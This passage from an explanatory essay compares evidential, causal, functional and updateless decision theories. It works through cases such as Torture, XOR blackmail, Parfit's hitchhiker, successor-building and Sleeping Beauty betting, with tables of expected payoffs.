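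They offer a case called Torture. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and hide the result from their captive, John. If it lands heads, they will free him, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell and sees a light in each. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed.

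Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and has to decide whether to pay.

If John doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he pays, there are two ways he could have come to see this red light:

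- Both lights are red. The second means nothing because he rigged it, so the chance of torture is 0.9.
- The light was green in the first round, and he is now seeing red in the second. One green light and one red light cancel out, so the chance of torture is 0.5.

John's credence in torture conditional on paying is an average of these figures, so it is below 0.9. He cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so he pays if he follows EDT. If he follows CDT or FDT, he keeps the dollar, because neither his action nor the output of his procedure affects the coin.

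The size of the drop depends on how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. On one minority view, John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so an EDT agent wouldn't pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. John then never has the same experience twice, and according to them, all the main views agree on the result. His credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Counting a large number of captives shows where the difference comes from:

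| Out of 2,000 captives | Never pay | Pay whenever they see red |
|---|---|---|
| Captives tortured | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Red lights seen by those facing torture | 1,800 | 1,890 |
| Red lights seen by those who go free | 200 | 290 |
| Share of red lights seen by those facing torture | 90% | 86.7% |

Paying adds 90 red lights in each group of captives. Each red light becomes slightly less alarming, but the same number of people are tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send some false alarms, so that each alarm is less worrying. An EDT agent wouldn't pay for future false alarms, since they wouldn't reduce her risk. But she would be glad to learn she had paid for them in the past, and in Torture, paying now is evidence that she has already paid.

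A familiar argument for EDT is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer than those who take both. The same kind of argument counts against EDT in Torture, where people who pay suffer just as often as everyone else and have less money.

Isaacs and Levinstein consider Torture stronger than earlier counterexamples because it only requires John to know that he would make the same choice twice, not a predictor with unusual powers. The tickle defence doesn't apply, because the evidence depends on what John chooses, not on what he feels beforehand. They concede that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required choices to be ratifiable, but they are sceptical of this requirement because it rules out every option in some problems.

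John uses all his evidence, so missing information can't explain this objection away. Torture counts against EDT as a general theory, but it doesn't show that evidence about a twin's choice is a bad reason to cooperate when the twin's choice brings a real benefit. Isaacs and Levinstein say that the case also works with twins who are sure to choose alike, instead of one man who forgets. Suppose that each twin sees one of the two lights, that they share the same fate, and that neither knows who went first. Each twin is right to infer that the other pays if he does, and an FDT agent would infer this as well. The mistake is to treat a change in what the lights indicate as a reason to pay. Neither twin can help the other by paying, whereas Bob's payment gives Alice $3.

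### Is there neutral ground?

In an online discussion of FDT, Soares said that the CDT and FDT ways of evaluating counterfactuals contradict each other but are each internally consistent. He was fairly confident that no argument would make a CDT agent wish to adopt FDT's counterfactuals, or an FDT agent wish to adopt CDT's. He said that people have both intuitions and have to settle the conflict some other way.

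His remark was about CDT and FDT, but EDT's critics face a similar difficulty. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent imagines her options badly, she can answer that she never meant her conditionals as counterfactuals. They can't refute her by saying that she chooses dominated actions (actions never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), because they themselves point out that every way of imagining one's options has its own notion of dominance. Taking both boxes dominates taking one by CDT's notion, and refraining from smoking dominates smoking by a notion based on conditional credences.

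Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare the utility agents actually get. This is less partisan, but someone still has to decide which agents to compare. In XOR blackmail, payers do better among people who have received the letter, while refusers do better among all homeowners. An EDT agent who already has the letter will think the first group is the relevant one, and an FDT agent will choose the second.

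Isaacs and Levinstein suggest that because any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard, the strongest argument against it is a case in which that standard looks foolish. This argument appeals to judgement and is not a proof, but it explains why Torture is more persuasive than Newcomb's problem. It is hard to defend a standard by which John gains from seeing more red lights when a coin fixed his chance of torture.

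EDT is harder to criticize in the game between copies. If Alice and Bob have learned nothing about each other's choices, there is no group of letter-holders to separate from everyone else, and pairs who pay do better than pairs who refuse. EDT and FDT both recommend paying, so a defender of FDT can't use the CDT agent's objection to EDT that each player could have kept a dollar.

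## Can an updateless evidential theory meet those objections?

An updateless version of evidential decision theory (EDT) meets most of these objections. An agent who follows it refuses XOR blackmail and keeps her money in Torture, as an FDT agent does. But ignoring her observations doesn't protect her from misleading correlations that have other sources, and an ordinary EDT agent may have no reason to become updateless.

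### Choosing a policy from earlier credences

An ordinary EDT agent updates on everything she has observed and then conditions on each action. An updateless EDT agent uses the credences she held before observing anything, conditions on each available policy, and follows the best one. In XOR blackmail, her earlier credence in termites is the same whichever policy she conditions on, and a policy of paying only adds to her expected costs, so she refuses even after the letter arrives.

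In Parfit's hitchhiker, an ordinary EDT agent makes the opposite mistake and fails to pay when paying would have saved her. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is sincere. Dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

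Once she is in the city, an ordinary EDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. A CDT agent does the same. Both can foresee this in the desert, so they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. An updateless EDT agent compares the two policies by the credences she held in the desert:

| Policy on reaching the city | Driver judges her correctly (0.99) | Driver misjudges her (0.01) | Expected loss |
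|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |

She pays, because that policy is better by $979,010. It would still be better if the driver were right only 50.03% of the time.

The calculation has to avoid the difficulty Garrabrant described, in which merely conditioning on "I pay if I reach the city" makes it seem less likely that she reaches it. Wei Dai's reading avoids this by treating the policy as the output of her source code, but she then has to be uncertain about what her own code outputs.

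The same method also works for Isaacs and Levinstein's Torture case. On the credences John had before he saw any light, his probability of being tortured is one half whether or not his policy is to pay, so paying only costs him money.

Updateless agents can also cooperate after learning things that would stop ordinary EDT agents from doing so. If Alice and Bob are copies and each sees a forecast of the other's choice, the policy "pay, whatever the forecast shows" leaves each $2 ahead. Finnveden describes another kind of deal, in which each agent might gain power but neither knows who will, and learning too much can make them lose the deal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob gets the chance to pay $1 to give the other $3. Before the toss, a shared policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1 to each of them. If Alice wins the toss, she pays if she is updateless, but if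 she follows ordinary EDT she keeps her dollar, because Bob can no longer send her anything.

Some people find it irrational to pay for a rescue that has already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker's problem to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see that both are full. They note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure, and conclude that intuitions so sensitive to how a problem is described deserve little trust. That conclusion also weakens the intuition that one should pay the driver, so the case for updatelessness has to rest mainly on how well updateless agents do.

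### Which part of functional decision theory does the work?

FDT differs from ordinary EDT in two ways. An FDT agent uses logical counterfactuals instead of conditioning, and she evaluates her options by her original credences instead of updating on her observations. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT, the agent conditions on both her observations and her action. In their formula for FDT, the observation only identifies which of her procedure's outputs she is setting. When an FDT agent does better than an ordinary EDT agent, either difference could be the reason.

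*Operationalizing FDT* separates them by asking two questions about how an agent supposes that her procedure has a certain output. Does she first cut the links in her graph that lead into that output? And does she forget facts downstream of it, such as the fact that she has reached the city? The answers give four theories:

| | Remembers downstream facts | Forgets downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
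| Cuts incoming links | FDT that remembers: refuses to pay the driver | FDT that forgets: pays the driver |
| Keeps incoming links | Ordinary EDT: refuses to pay the driver | EDT that forgets: pays the driver |

In the essay's version of the hitchhiker problem, the rescue is worth 1,000 units and the payment costs 1. An agent who forgets that she is in the city compares 999 units for paying with 0 for refusing, so she pays. An agent who remembers compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, so she refuses. Both agents choose the same way if the incoming links are cut.

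Cutting them doesn't help in XOR blackmail either. An FDT agent who remembered the letter would know that either she has termites or she pays, but not both. If she set her procedure's output to "pay", it would follow that she has no termites, so she would pay, just as an ordinary EDT agent does. FDT's advantage over ordinary EDT in these two problems therefore comes entirely from ignoring observations.

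In an exchange quoted in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Soares similarly said that not updating on observations accounts for much of what he and others used to credit to choosing policies. FDT agents refuse blackmail, for example, because of the effect refusing has in the world where nobody blackmails them, even though they can see that they aren't in that world.

However, an EDT agent who forgets only downstream facts still needs a graph to identify them. This brings back the problem of specifying logical dependence, which EDT was supposed to avoid. A fully updateless EDT agent doesn't need the graph, because she ignores all her observations.

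Choosing whole policies is a separate step from ignoring observations, and it matters when cooperating agents are in different positions. Suppose two copies wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and each gets $100 if one presses button A and the other presses button B. An agent who considers only what her procedure should output in the red room can't tell which button is better, because that depends on its output in the blue room. EDT and FDT agents can both compare whole policies instead, and so choose "A in red, B in blue".

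### Would an EDT agent choose to become updateless?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use. Ordinary EDT doesn't, since an EDT agent in the desert would choose to bind herself to pay the driver. But an example of Finnveden's shows that she wouldn't necessarily turn herself into an updateless EDT agent.

Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other $10. Each parent can build either a defector, which never pays, or an updateless EDT agent. Alice is almost certain that two updateless successors would act alike. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob builds one, and she doesn't regard her own choice of successor as evidence about his. Neither the parents nor the successors observe anything about the other side's choices.

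If Alice builds an updateless successor, it pays, because paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and refusing is worth about nothing. Bob's updateless successor, if he builds one, pays for the same reason. Alice makes a different comparison:

| Alice's successor | Bob built an updateless agent (0.5) | Bob built a defector (0.5) | Expected gain for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless agent | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
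| Defector | $10 | $0 | $5 |

She builds the defector. Her successor would have been linked to Bob's, but she herself isn't linked to Bob, so she sees its payment as a wasted dollar. If Bob reasons the same way, both successors defect and nobody gains anything.

The result would change if Alice saw her choice of successor as evidence about Bob's. If her building an updateless agent made it more likely by d that Bob did too, she would gain 10d − 1 dollars by building one, which is positive whenever d is above 0.1. She would also have a strong reason to build one if each side could see what the other had built. Finnveden expects that, in general, an EDT agent wants her successor to help the agents she was linked to when she built it, and not the agents the successor is linked to. He also expects her to want it to keep gathering evidence about who those agents were.

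An FDT agent in Alice's position would also build the defector, as long as Bob's choice of successor didn't depend on her procedure. The example is therefore no reason to prefer FDT, but it shows that an ordinary EDT agent won't always choose to become updateless. Someone who thinks such an agent should be updateless anyway needs a further principle, for example that a decision should be the best one by the credences the agent held before her observations. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* questions this principle. It argues that once the coin has landed, the outcome that didn't happen doesn't exist, and that an agent who made no commitment has no reason to keep giving it weight.

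### Blackmail by proof

*Operationalizing FDT* describes a logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in life, before she has heard of updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money wouldn't cause her to survive, either physically or logically, but she is certain to survive conditional on burning it and certain to die soon conditional on keeping it.

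Ignoring her observations doesn't help her, because she proved the statement instead of observing it. An EDT agent who only forgets downstream facts still burns the money, but an FDT agent who also cuts the incoming links keeps it. FDT's counterfactuals therefore change the outcome in this problem, though they don't in the hitchhiker problem or ordinary XOR blackmail.

The essay suggests that a committed evidential theorist might accept that burning the money is right, while someone who thinks in terms of logical causation would keep it because burning it doesn't prevent her death. It also suggests that the agent could be logically updateless, choosing the policy that looked best before she found the proof. At that point she saw no connection between burning money and dying, so she would have wanted to keep the $10.

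Another response is to doubt that the situation could arise. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns of the connection by observing a letter from a trustworthy predictor. An agent who never updates on observations would have to deduce it from logic alone, and it is hard to see how she could unless burning the money had a logical effect on whether she dies. This is plausible, but *Operationalizing FDT* adds that an impossible case might still be a fair test of which decisions are correct.

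A logically updateless agent can't ignore everything she has proved, because then she couldn't calculate expected utilities, so she has to decide which proofs to ignore. FDT agents have the same problem. Suppose a predictor asks an agent for $100 because a certain digit of pi is odd, and says it would have given her $10,000 if the digit had been even and it had predicted that she would pay in the odd case. Before she knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The digit doesn't depend on her choice, so an FDT agent who ignores only facts that do depend on it still knows that the digit is odd. She refuses to pay unless she is also logically updateless, and the same is true of an EDT agent.

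### Counting the same evidence twice

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

One common answer uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for updating on one's own existence. It weights each possible world's probability by the number of observers in it who have the agent's current experience. Beauty has this experience twice if the coin landed tails and once if it landed heads, so her credence in tails is 2/3.

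Suppose each time she wakes up, the experimenters offer her a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed tails and costs her a stake if it landed heads. An EDT agent reasons that if the coin landed tails, she accepts the bet on both days and wins $2. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × stake and accepts any stake below $4. This means she accepts odds of up to 4:1, although her credence in tails justifies only 2:1. At a stake of $3, she would lose $3 if the coin landed heads and win $2 if it landed tails, an average loss of 50 cents per experiment.

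She counts the second awakening twice, once when she raises her credence in tails and again when she adds up her winnings. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a pair of bets, adapted from the philosopher R. A. Briggs, that exploits this mistake. With the essay's small margin set at 10 cents, they are:

- On Sunday, Beauty can win $15.20 if the coin lands heads and lose $14.90 if it lands tails.
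- At each awakening, she can lose $19.90 if it landed heads and win $5.10 if it landed tails.

The first bet is worth 15 cents to her on Sunday. At each awakening, she values the second at 2/3 × $10.20 − 1/3 × $19.90, or about 17 cents. If she accepts every bet, she loses $4.70 however the coin lands.

FDT seems to have the same problem. If Beauty sets the output of her procedure to "accept", she accepts at both awakenings, so she also counts two wins. Forgetting downstream facts doesn't prevent this, because whether she is awake doesn't depend on whether she bets. *Operationalizing FDT* reports finding no elegant solution and recommends that FDT agents, like EDT agents, never update on their observations.

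| Beauty's theory | Credence in tails used for the bet | Wins she counts if tails | Highest stake to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1 | $2 |
| EDT or FDT with SIA | 2/3 | 2 | $4 |
| Updateless EDT or FDT | 1/2 | 2 | $2 |

A CDT agent can update safely because she counts only the bet she is currently making. An updateless EDT or FDT agent reaches the same odds by counting both bets and keeping her credence in tails at one half.

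The problem can also arise without memory loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example by Paul Christiano in which a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. Before seeing the report, the agent gave the statement a probability of one half. In a large universe, many copies of her might face the same bet. If the statement is true, 99% of them see the same report, and if it is false, only 1% do. An EDT agent who cares about all her copies' winnings and updates on the report therefore counts the evidence twice, and bets at odds of 9,801:1 (99 × 99 to 1). If she doesn't update first, she bets at 99:1, as common sense suggests. People who take part in ECL already believe in such a universe, so the problem could affect many of their decisions.

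*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that updating is still reasonable. If Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would commit to refusing the second bet. If she can't, then on waking she thinks tails is likely enough to accept it. According to the essay, a loss that appears only from her perspective on Sunday is no reason to refuse. It is also odd, on this view, for someone's beliefs about a coin to depend on their decision theory, or on whether they care about their copies. An EDT Beauty who cared only about the money at stake in her current awakening wouldn't double count.

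Even if we accept the argument about commitment, Beauty ends up $4.70 poorer whenever she can't bind herself in advance. The argument about beliefs is stronger, but it doesn't count against updateless EDT because, as the essay notes, an updateless agent's decisions don't depend on how she updates her beliefs. Beauty can believe that tails has a probability of 2/3 and still choose her bets using her credences from Sunday.

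A less drastic remedy is to rule out only those worlds in which nobody has the agent's current experience. Beauty's credence in tails then stays at one half, and she bets at 2:1. But according to the essay, a bookmaker can still exploit an EDT agent who uses this rule if other agents in slightly different situations make the same decisions as she does.

An agent who refuses to update on observations also needs a rule for what counts as an observation. *Operationalizing FDT* allows her to learn from mathematical arguments she works through in her head but not from a calculator's display, which counts as an observation. The paper calls this distinction arbitrary and ugly. Updateless EDT and FDT agents would both need it.

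### What still separates the two theories?

Updateless EDT and FDT still differ when a cause of an agent's policy also affects outcomes she cares about. Alice and Bob's shared upbringing can be such a cause. If it influences Alice only by giving her an inclination that she can notice, an updateless EDT agent in her place refuses to pay, because her policy for responding to the inclination isn't evidence of how the staff raised them. But if a generous upbringing also makes people more likely to adopt generous policies, her policy is evidence about Bob, and she may pay. An FDT agent disregards that evidence and refuses in both cases.

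For the same reason, an updateless EDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem if the lesion affects only her urges. If it also affects which policy she adopts, she may refrain from smoking, while an FDT agent smokes either way. *Operationalizing FDT* doesn't try to settle what EDT recommends here, because the answer may depend on which part of her algorithm the agent identifies with.

This disagreement matters for ECL because an updateless EDT agent can count such links to distant agents as reasons to cooperate, but an FDT agent who cuts them can't.

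Updatelessness also doesn't help an EDT agent in the cosmic ray problem, because she has no observation to ignore. The two theories recommend different actions in the logical version of XOR blackmail too, unless both agents are logically updateless.

*Operationalizing FDT* asks whether there is any reason to prefer logical causation to a "highly-updateless EDT", and answers that a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. In the hitchhiker problem, an updateless EDT agent pays because paying is the best policy according to her earlier credences, and an FDT agent can add that her paying logically causes the rescue. A reader objected that the essay then compares the theories mostly by whether their verdicts seem right, which can't decide between two theories that both tell the agent to pay.
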